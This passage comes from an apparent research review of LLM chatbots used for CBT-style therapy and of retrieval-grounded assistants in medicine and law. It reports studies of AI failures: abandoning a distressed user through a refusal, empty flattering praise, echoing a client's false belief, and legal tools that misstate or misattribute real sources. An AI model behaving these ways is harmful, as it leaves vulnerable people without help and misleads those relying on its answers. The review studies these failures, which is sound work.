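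*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study from the same group, compared models with human peer counsellors. It found that the chatbots kept to CBT more closely than the counsellors, who tended to drift from it, according to *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025). Poor adherence alone therefore can't explain the models' lapses.

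The 2025 study by Iftikhar and colleagues is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, since it does not give a rate for each violation. The client's side of the simulated sessions was fixed, so nobody could object to a bad reply or be hurt by it. The study also used early models, up to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2.

*Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in conversations with real users. The chatbot, CRBoT, used GPT-4 to guide people through cognitive restructuring, a CBT technique in which a person identifies a distressing thought, questions whether it is true, and replaces it with a more balanced one. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 had 95 conversations with it. Four clinicians who had not helped design CRBoT read the logs, and all agreed that it followed these steps.

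The clinicians objected mostly to minor wording choices that gave the chatbot too much authority. It ended a question with "right?", which one clinician would avoid because anxious people often agree just to please. It sometimes supplied the evidence against a user's thought instead of letting the user find it. When one user gave hardly any example, it replied, "That's a great example!" A clinician worried that people would start working for the praise and feel they had failed when it stopped.

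CRBoT also misinterpreted what people meant. It treated "maybe" as agreement, although in therapy the word is often closer to a no. It tried to correct anger that may have been a healthy response to someone's behavior. When one user gave a series of short, uninterested replies, CRBoT went on to the next step, much as some therapists in the 1996 depression study did with reluctant patients.

Some of the assistant's advice was unsuitable. It suggested that a user who had forgotten a friend's birthday explain this to the friend, and the user replied that doing so would be rude. One clinician pointed out that advice to talk to someone could be dangerous if that person was physically abusive.

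It is unclear whether any of this hurt the users. Wang and colleagues excluded people with severe symptoms and did not measure whether anyone felt better or worse. Clinicians looking for faults would probably find some in a human therapist's transcripts too. But the faults they found in CRBoT's transcripts could plausibly lose a user's trust, and checking only whether CRBoT completed its three steps would have missed all of them.

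### When someone in crisis departs from the plan

Cognitive restructuring is a way to question a thought and offers little guidance when someone mentions suicide, so designers often add a separate check. In CRBoT, another GPT-4 prompt scanned users' messages for extreme distress or references to self-harm, and the chatbot showed helplines if the scan found either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model detected suicidal thoughts with 82 per cent accuracy, but they also read the logs themselves several times a day.

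In a large service, a check that is 82 per cent accurate would miss some suicidal messages and raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages are suicidal, and that the check is right 82 per cent of the time about both suicidal and ordinary messages. It would catch about eight of the ten suicidal messages and miss two. It would also raise false alarms about 178 ordinary messages, so fewer than one in 20 alarms would be real. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer people but interrupt even more ordinary conversations.

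Scripted assistants have both overreacted and underreacted to possible signs of crisis. A user who had written only of "hurting myself with these conversations" got stuck in Tessa's crisis module, while Wysa let testers who had expressed suicidal intent dismiss its questions and change the subject.

In May 2024, Scholich and colleagues tested how seven generative chatbots handled a crisis. They sent each one the same messages from a fictional user with depression and social anxiety, who eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. Only three gave a phone number. Gemini provided a suicide hotline before the user mentioned suicide. Claude and Character.ai did not give a number until two messages after the user had disclosed the suicidal thoughts.

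Seventeen licensed therapists read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They noticed that the chatbots gave firm advice about ordinary problems but became tentative in the emergency, saying things like "please don't do that". Therapists usually avoid giving instructions, but when someone may be in danger, they ask directly about plans and means and stay with the person until help is in place. One therapist observed that a chatbot let the user go once the user had promised to visit an emergency department.

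These models are now old, and the researchers tested only one suicidal scenario. But in the simulated conversations with teenagers described earlier, general-purpose chatbots also failed to point to help about 25 per cent of the time. A protocol would plausibly reduce such failures, because the questions in a basic risk assessment are short and standard, and a program can show a phone number without using the model.

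### Turning away someone who needed help

An assistant that refuses to answer can't give bad advice, but it can leave a distressed person without help. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a simulated client, upset about being rejected, who wrote of feeling lonely and said it was "too depressing". The model apologised, replied that it was unable to provide the help the client needed, and recommended a mental health professional or a trusted person, but gave no phone number.

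One of the psychologists called this refusal further rejection and abandonment, and said that in a real setting it could do more harm. The psychologist wanted the model to respond with compassion, explain the limits of its training and give the number of a crisis line. Another thought the client should ideally have gone straight to a person with more training. The refusal probably came from the model's general safety training, not its CBT instructions, so a developer who checked only those instructions might not anticipate it.

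Refusals may also affect some people more than others. One peer counsellor found that the platform often blocked messages about abuse by a woman as violations of its terms, but continued the session when the abuser was a man. In another session, a user's account of shame about a ritual in a minority faith triggered an automatic warning. These reports come from a handful of testers, but responding to someone's first disclosure of abuse with a warning would be a serious failure.

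People can also lose help when an organisation withdraws an assistant. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the association's helpline in the year before it closed. Once the association also took down its chatbot, Tessa, people could use neither, though the association still offered a screening tool and a map of other services. It was right to withdraw Tessa, which gave dieting advice, but the withdrawal would have done less harm if the helpline had still been open.

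### What freer chatbots get wrong

Chatbots without a therapeutic protocol make mistakes that a protocol might prevent. Scholich and colleagues had the 17 therapists answer the same messages as the seven chatbots. One scenario ended in suicidal thoughts, and another was about a conflict between the user's girlfriend and parents. Two raters then counted how often each technique appeared in the replies.

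| Average number of uses | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |

All five differences were statistically reliable. The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words as the therapists, which left more room for advice and reassurance, but the extra length can't explain why they asked for detail about half as often. The therapists typed their answers into a survey, so they may have been briefer than they would be with a real client.

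The chatbots gave much of their advice before they had enough information. In the family scenario, Pi criticised the girlfriend's "anger and threats", which one therapist thought was unfair to her without more information. After only two messages on the subject, Replika suggested that the other user had symptoms of social anxiety. Half of the therapists liked how this reply normalised the symptoms, and half worried that it sounded like a diagnosis.

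A protocol could require an assistant to ask about the situation before suggesting anything, and a program like the one in the breakup chatbot *overit* could enforce that. It could also limit how often the assistant reassures someone before helping them work out what to do.

Agreement with false beliefs is harder to prevent. One of Iftikhar and colleagues' simulated clients seemed out of touch with reality, imagining conversations and believing that her father wished she had never been born. CBT calls for examining the evidence for such a belief, but the model, despite its CBT instructions, restated the belief and expressed sympathy for how heavy a burden it must be. All three psychologists thought this made things worse. The reply called the belief a feeling, not a fact, so it was closer to sympathy than to outright agreement, but it did not ask why she believed it. *overit*'s separate instructions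 for exploring and challenging beliefs are a more promising safeguard than a general instruction to follow CBT, though the *overit* trial did not test them on anyone like this client.

Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Empathy* that developers should build language models into clearly specified therapeutic protocols instead of offering general-purpose chatbots for therapy. They cite Scholich and colleagues' comparison with therapists, the study of CRBoT, and a suicide-intervention chatbot whose users rated it highly for support and safety. The comparison supports their argument. The users' ratings are weaker support, since people can feel safe with an assistant that would fail them in an emergency. CRBoT is an awkward example, because it had a specified protocol and still gave unsuitable advice and empty praise. A rule that the assistant must ask questions before giving advice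 might have prevented some of that, but a rule for recognising when "maybe" means no is much harder to write.

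## How much error does answering from approved documents remove?

Retrieval grounding can remove most of a model's invented claims when test questions come from the approved documents, but it often adds little and can make answers worse when the questions come from elsewhere. Nearly all of this evidence concerns test answers, so it is unclear whether grounding leads to better decisions or better health.

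### From a question to a cited answer

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device. Suppose a midwife is treating a pregnant woman with dangerously high blood pressure and asks when to hold back the next dose of magnesium sulphate. The assistant would answer in five steps:

1. **Splitting.** Before anyone uses the assistant, a program cuts 87 guideline documents into 63,650 passages, using the headings as boundaries. Each passage has a label with its source and page number.
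2. **Turning text into numbers.** A small model converts each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It converts the midwife's question in the same way.
3. **Ranking.** The program compares the question's vector with those of the passages and keeps the three closest matches.
4. **Inserting.** The program puts the three passages into the prompt with the question. If the search has worked, one of them comes from page 204 of a World Health Organization guide. It lists three reasons to withhold or delay the drug: fewer than 16 breaths a minute, no knee reflex, or less than 30 mL of urine an hour over the previous four hours.
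5. **Writing.** A language model composes the answer and cites the passages.

A common way to compare two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

If the question and each passage were represented by two numbers instead of 768, a question at (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.96 with a passage at (4, 3) and 0 with a passage at (4, −3), so the first passage would rank higher.

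Some systems add a keyword search to the similarity search, which helps when an exact drug name matters more than a general resemblance. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) scored each passage as 1/(60 + its rank) in each search and added the two scores. A passage ranked fourth in both searches would get 0.0313, slightly more than the 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one and tenth in the other. Another model then compared the top 20 passages with the question more carefully and chose five for the prompt.

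### What grounding leaves open

The first four steps limit what the assistant can look up. The fifth leaves the model fairly free, because it can still draw on everything it learned in training. It can add to a passage, misread a threshold or ignore the passage. A developer can tell it to use only the passages, but models sometimes break such instructions, as the tests with company handbooks showed.

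Grounding limits only what an assistant may rely on, so the midwife's assistant could report all three warning signs correctly without asking whether she had checked for them. A manual constrains what the assistant does, and could require it to ask.

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two kidney-care chatbots built with the same model and the same approved guidelines. Both gave answers grounded in the guidelines, but only the second had a rule to check the patient's own test results first. When a dialysis patient asked, "Can I eat bananas?", the first chatbot replied that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The second asked for a recent potassium level and, when it was high, advised against bananas and suggested alternatives.

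Instructions about what to do can also matter more than the documents. The Zanzibar assistant originally told users to see a doctor in 32.7 per cent of test cases instead of explaining the first steps of treatment. Ren kept the same documents but rewrote the instructions to treat the user as a clinician and require concrete first steps before any referral. Such answers fell to 3.2 per cent of cases, and the share of experts' key facts that appeared in the answers doubled from 14 to 28 per cent. Potentially harmful answers also rose from 12.8 to 15.7 per cent, since a model that gives concrete advice more often has more chances to be wrong.

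### Testing a model on the guideline it can read

Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which found that models performed better on biomedical tasks with retrieval (odds ratio 1.35, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If a model would otherwise answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, that ratio would raise the figure to about 76 per cent and remove about a fifth of its mistakes. But this average covers a range of systems, so it doesn't show how much an approved guideline would improve a particular model.

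Vollmer and colleagues had five models answer 50 questions based on a German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each answer with a reference answer from the same guideline, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5, and flagged any answer that made up specifics or contradicted the reference or established knowledge. In the table, the shortfall is 5 minus a model's average score.

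| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Share of shortfall removed | Answers with invented or false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 37% | 28% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 39% | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 52% | 58% → 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 58% | 64% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 59% | 36% → 4% |

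Overall, grounding cut the share of answers with invented or false claims from 42 to 4 per cent, a reduction of about nine-tenths. It also removed about half of the shortfall in accuracy, though the gains for GPT-5-chat and DeepSeek were not statistically reliable.

These figures probably overstate how much grounding reduces error. The test covered a single guideline, which the grounded model could consult, and the standard instructions asked for recommendation grades where possible. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about these grades or the strength of the evidence. A model without the guideline was unlikely to know such details, so the instructions may have encouraged it to guess.

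The size of the drop also depends on who decides what counts as invented. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged only 1.3 per cent of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the AI judge flagged 36 per cent. When the surgeons rescored answers later, they flagged about as many overall as the judge did. But by then they could tell 98.5 per cent of the time whether a model had used the guideline, so they may have expected the grounded answers to be better. The grounded answers were also much shorter (an average of 264 words, compared with 484), which left less room for mistakes, but the drop remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

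An assistant that already searches the web can also improve if it searches only approved sites. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of the search assistant Perplexity on 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines. Each version answered once with the whole web available and once with only the sites that publish those guidelines and related journals, and repeated this four times. Neurologists scored the answers without knowing which setting had produced them.

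Restricting the assistant to approved documents raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 78 per cent in the basic version, and from 80 to 88 and 81 to 89 per cent in the two stronger ones. In each version, the restriction removed about four in ten of the answers that fell short of correct. In the stronger versions, however, the share of answers rated plainly wrong hardly changed, so the improvement came mostly from fixing incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers. Because potentially harmful advice was counted as plainly wrong, the eight-point gain overstates how much the restriction reduced harm.

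### When the documents add little

The results are much weaker when the questions don't come from the documents. Ren tested the Zanzibar assistant on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, with reference answers that did not come from the assistant's 87 guidelines. Under the improved instructions, the assistant's answers contained 33 per cent of the key facts without the documents and 28 per cent with them. About 16 per cent of answers were harmful either way.

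Using a larger model did not solve the problem. On a second set of health questions, adding the documents lowered the small model's score by 0.01 and lowered the score of a model about eight times its size by 0.10. The larger model's drop is substantial, because models of about that size scored around 0.26 without documents. Perhaps its training had already covered much of the information it needed, and the documents mainly interfered with its answers.

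The assistant saw only three passages for each Kenyan case, and only about 40 per cent of those were relevant. Ren argues that the main problem is how models use the passages, since the collection contained something relevant for 96.5 per cent of the cases, but that figure pools the top 20 results of seven search methods. A better search method, which raised the relevant share from 27 to 40 per cent, did not improve the answers. But most passages were still irrelevant, so this was a weak test of how well the model uses good ones. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section of the cancer guideline directly, it averaged 4.96 out of 5 and the judge detected no false claims.

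Giving an assistant documents on the wrong subject can make its answers less accurate. An earlier version of the Zanzibar assistant answered 53.7 per cent of more than 23,000 medical exam questions correctly without its maternity guidelines. With them, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, because most of the questions were about other areas of medicine.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found a similar pattern with five open models, ten sets of medical questions and four document collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8 per cent without retrieval, 80.9 per cent with research abstracts and 77.3 per cent with doctors' replies to patients online. The clearest gain came from using research abstracts to answer questions based on the same kind of abstracts. None of the collections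 was an approved guideline. For open-ended questions, the main measure was how many words an answer shared with a reference, which is a poor guide to whether medical advice is correct.

Small models may gain more from medical training than from retrieving documents. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compares the two approaches in models with 4 billion parameters. The medically trained model scored 6.8 points higher than the general one, while retrieval did not reliably improve either model's score. The retrieved documents were explanations of exam answers, which are less authoritative than guidelines, and the medical training may already have covered most of their content.

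Retrieval may not help even when the questions closely match the documents. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, the questions were based on a single guideline about preventing heart infections, but retrieval did not reliably improve the answers of either the models or the students.

Answers drawn from approved documents can also leave out too much. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes a system that answered from documents on liver disease. Specialists judged its answers more accurate than some from general-purpose models, but less complete and less safe. An assistant that only repeats a correct passage may omit a warning that a model not limited to the documents would have added.

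### Do stronger models still gain?

Within a single study, the models that do best without documents tend to gain the least from them. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology exam questions, with and without access to 123 guideline and textbook documents. The table shows six of the models.

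| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with documents | Share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 9% |

A model that already does well has fewer mistakes to fix, so it usually gains fewer points. But retrieval also removed a smaller share of DeepSeek R1's mistakes, and the gains for DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Mistral were not statistically reliable. Llama's very large gain is partly due to its tendency to choose answer A when it didn't have the documents.

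Claude 3.7 Sonnet started slightly ahead of Mistral and gained about twice as many points, so knowledge can't be the only factor in how much a model gains. Claude may have used the passages better, or it may have found better ones, because each model rewrote the questions into its own search queries.

The results from Vollmer and colleagues are another reason not to assume that strong models no longer need the documents. On another 25 questions about the same cancer guideline, GPT-5-chat gained 0.64 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.07), about twice its gain on the original 50. DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as the much weaker Mistral, after gaining only 0.36 on the original 50. A strong model's gain seems to depend heavily on which questions it is asked.

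It is hard to say how much approved documents would help the strongest models of late 2026, because all five models in the cancer guideline test were available in 2025. The benefit has probably shrunk for widely taught medicine, which newer models are more likely to get right without the documents. It should last longer for guidelines published after a model's training and for a hospital's private procedures, because neither would be in the model's training data.

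Vollmer and colleagues also expect the gain in accuracy to fade as models improve. They think the lasting advantage will be that readers can trace an answer to a particular version of a guideline. That seems right, but tracing prevents harm only if someone checks the source, and a midwife may not have time to do that during an emergency.

### From test answers to patients

No randomised trial seems to have yet compared the same assistant with and without approved documents and measured patients' decisions or health. Trials of any kind are rare in this field. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a review of 4,609 papers on clinical language models from 2022 to 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

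The closest evidence comes from the trial by Hwang and colleagues, who randomly assigned dialysis patients in South Korea to one of their two kidney chatbots or to usual care. Forty-two patients completed the four weeks, 14 in each group. The main outcome was how much information patients felt they still needed about their medication, diet and test results, each rated from 1 to 5.

Patients given the ordinary grounded chatbot did no better than those given usual care. At the end, they rated their need for information about medication at 3.86, compared with 3.71 under usual care (*d* = 0.13, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.61 to 0.87). With so few patients, that result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a substantial disadvantage.

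The chatbot that also checked patients' own data did better than the ordinary one, with a rating of 2.93 (*d* = −0.86, interval −1.63 to −0.08). Its advantage over usual care was not statistically reliable. The results for diet were the same, and each chatbot's average and standard deviation were identical for the two needs. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to patients rating the two needs similarly, but an exact match is an odd coincidence, so it seems safer to count the two results as one.

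Patients might also feel less need for information without being better off, for example if a chatbot had wrongly reassured them. The groups did not differ reliably in their knowledge of kidney disease, their confidence in managing it or how well they kept to their treatment, though four weeks may have been too short for those to change. Since both chatbots used approved guidelines, the trial can't show what grounding contributed. If its main result holds up, it is evidence for adding rules about the individual patient to an assistant that is already grounded.

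Hwang and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with prostate cancer were more satisfied and remembered more with a grounded chatbot than with ordinary educational materials. An ungrounded chatbot might have had the same effect, because patients could ask it questions too.

For treatment decisions, the evidence still comes from test cases. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a model that, given access to guidelines on bipolar depression, identified suitable next treatments about as often as expert clinicians and chose poor treatments less often than community clinicians. This is encouraging because the wrong drug can make someone with bipolar depression worse, but no patient received a treatment on the model's suggestion.

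## What errors remain when an assistant answers from approved documents?

Assistants that answer from approved documents now rarely seem to invent sources. More often, they rely on a real document that is outdated or irrelevant, or attribute to a document a claim it does not contain. These errors are harder to notice because the cited document exists.

Take the midwife in Zanzibar who asks when to hold back the next dose of magnesium sulphate. Her guide lists three warning signs, one of which is fewer than 16 breaths a minute. The answer could go wrong in six ways:

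1. The guide is out of date, and a newer edition gives a different limit.
2. The search misses the right page and returns one on how to store the drug.
3. The passages explain how to start treatment but not when to stop, and the model supplies a limit anyway.
4. The right passage is there, but the model misreads it or writes "12 breaths" because it remembers that figure from training.
5. The answer is correct, but it cites a page that doesn't mention breathing.
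6. The answer repeats the guide correctly, but the woman already shows signs of an overdose and needs treatment for that.

### A test of three legal research tools

The most detailed count of such errors comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools in spring 2024. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search court decisions and statutes. LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The third, Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, searches only articles and guides by the company's legal editors.

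The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general questions, such as problems from the bar exam. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because a court had recently changed the rule. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision, and 22 contained a false assumption. One of these 22 asked for a case establishing that pedestrians steal energy when they block the sun from someone's solar panels.

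An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or left a key claim without a citation. People graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85 per cent of the time.

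| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

*Trust But Verify*, a guide for lawyers, gives the figures for GPT-4. The tools gave between a quarter and three-fifths fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4. The reduction was much larger in the test on the German mouth cancer guideline, where grounding removed about nine-tenths of the answers with invented or false claims. Unlike a single guideline, which is mostly consistent, a legal database contains centuries of decisions that contradict and replace one another.

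Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of grounding. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases, which it had to do from memory, and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. These instructions probably encouraged it to guess. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than their access to documents.

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but mainly because its narrow collection of approved material kept it from fully answering most questions. When it did give a full answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4, so the approved material did not make those answers more reliable.

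Westlaw's answers were also longer than those of Lexis+ AI, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk of error, the error rate for Lexis+ AI would have risen from 17 to about 26 per cent had its answers been as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between their error rates.

### What the companies objected to

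The researchers first published their results without testing Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company complained they had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, which it said was not meant for researching primary law. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

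Thomson Reuters replied that its testing showed an accuracy of about 90 per cent, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. LexisNexis told LawSites that its analysis had found far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers defined the word more broadly, and that it had released a better version in late April 2024.

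The point about versions is fair, so the figures are best treated as a baseline for early 2024. The objection to the definition of hallucination is weaker. Magesh and colleagues point out that if a working link to a real case were enough to avoid a hallucination, a tool could cite the same famous case in every answer and never hallucinate.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, which may partly explain the gap between 42 and 90 per cent. They say their rates do not estimate how often ordinary queries go wrong. Thomson Reuters did not publish its test data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to the difficulty of the questions.

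### Which errors have become rarer?

A newer test suggests that legal tools have improved, though it can't show by how much. For *VLAIR*, Vals AI put 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist legal tools and to ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal tools scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 per cent. The legal tools' main advantage was the quality of their sources, for which they scored 6 points higher on average.

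Those scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones, because the graders could give partial credit and most questions specified the jurisdiction to search. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears in the results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published average may therefore be better than the average for the whole market.

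Misused cases now seem to be a bigger problem than invented ones. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which an American appeals court criticised a lawyer whose staff had prepared a brief with CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. We can't tell from one brief how often such errors occur, but these occurred with a tool newer than those tested in 2024.

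The evidence from clinical guidelines is more encouraging. The mouth cancer test suggests that a good model now misreads or invents very little when it is given the right passage from one current guideline.

The legal tools of 2024 already seldom agreed with a user's false assumption. Such agreement contributed to at most 6 per cent of any tool's hallucinated answers. The grading was lenient on this point, though, because a tool that reported finding nothing on the subject was marked correct.

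### When the source is no longer valid

In a trial run before the main legal test, Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the current standard for abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The case it cited was real and no court had overturned it, but it described an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overruled. Checking whether the cited case was still valid would have missed the error.

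Dating sources and marking the invalid ones is still an obvious precaution, and Westlaw does this for court decisions. But Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw its tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, then looked for citations and suppressed any with a warning flag. If so, the safeguard left the error in place and removed the reader's best clue to it. Removing invalid passages before the model writes would be safer, although the model might still reproduce the old rule from its training data.

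Another option is to rank passages by their authority. *ClinicBot*, a chatbot that answers from clinical guidelines, organises its evidence by grade, because a passage can closely match the question and still be weak evidence. *ClinicBot* (2026) argues that most medical systems treat everything they retrieve as equally good. Graded passages still need dates, however, because a recommendation based on strong evidence can also go out of date.

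An approved collection can become outdated. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT's sources were better than those of the legal tools only on questions that needed the latest information. ChatGPT could search the open web, while legal tools often search only their own databases.

### When the search finds the wrong passage

A search for text that resembles the question can retrieve irrelevant material. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a crime under a mistaken belief about the facts, it relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Ask Practical Law AI, given a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The relevant material was on negligence, a word the question didn't use.

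Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to each error. An error could have several causes.

| Share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
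| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false assumption | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The table makes Westlaw's search look much better than it was, because Westlaw hallucinated more often for other reasons. Poor searches contributed to errors in about 8 per cent of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7 per cent of all Westlaw answers. Faulty reasoning did so in about 5 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 20 per cent for Westlaw. The researchers partly guessed at these causes, since they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which parts the model received.

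Retrieving the wrong document can be worse than retrieving none. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) examines systems that write chest X-ray reports with the help of reports on similar past images. In 24 of 28 cases, the system retrieved a report on an abnormal X-ray for a normal one, and the model reproduced the other patient's abnormal finding, often word for word.

Discarding matches below a certain level of similarity wouldn't have helped. The images matched closely because they showed the same part of the body and were taken in the same way, and this similarity had little to do with disease. The paper proposes a safeguard, which has not yet been built, that would use a past report only if a separate prediction suggests that both patients have the same condition.

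For questions in words, the tool could identify the underlying issue before it searches. In the plane crash example, it would first have to recognise a negligence claim. Magesh and colleagues suggest expanding the query in this way, but they did not test how many errors it would prevent.

### Answering when the passages do not settle the question

Even a relevant passage may not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the only passage places Ali in Paris. That passage is insufficient because it could refer to Paris, France or Paris, Texas. If another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient.

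A model labelled passages as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels were right for 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples. In one widely used set of test questions, the passages were insufficient 55.4 per cent of the time.

Models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. The share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84 to 52 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 19 per cent, and GPT-4o's hardly changed (34 to 31 per cent). Some of this drop is welcome, because some passages contained the answer and the models got more questions right overall. But when the passages were insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer where a cautious assistant would have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident.

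The simplest remedy is to block the answer whenever the passages are insufficient. This would also block many correct answers, since the leading models were right 35 to 62 per cent of the time in such cases. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages, or a passage supplied the one fact it lacked. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, which a hospital might prefer to block.

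Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, and had the model decline when the combined score was low. Compared with using that estimate alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 per cent on one set of questions when it answered about 70 per cent of them. For the smaller model Gemma, adding the label made no improvement on the hardest set.

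An assistant that declines questions withholds correct answers as well as wrong ones. For example, an assistant that would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly might decline 30, including 15 it would have got right. It then answers 55 of the remaining 70 correctly, or 79 per cent, and its wrong answers fall from 30 to 15. But 15 people who would have received a correct answer receive none. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and where else those people can ask.

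Training a model to answer "I don't know" worked less well. After training on examples with that answer, Mistral could decline more often, but it also answered fewer questions correctly. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

### Misread passages and unsupported citations

Some of the legal tools' mistakes reversed the meaning of a source. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision about repaying fraudulent loans but stated the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it attributed a promise about users' intellectual property to a court, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement.

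Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked on the link would find a real decision on the right subject and would have to read it closely to notice the problem. Magesh and colleagues think this may make such errors more dangerous than invented cases.

A second program can check an answer against the passages after the model has written it. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes one for medical answers. It splits an answer into separate claims and decides whether the evidence supports or contradicts each one. The two basic scores are

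faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

and

contradiction rate = contradicted claims / all claims.

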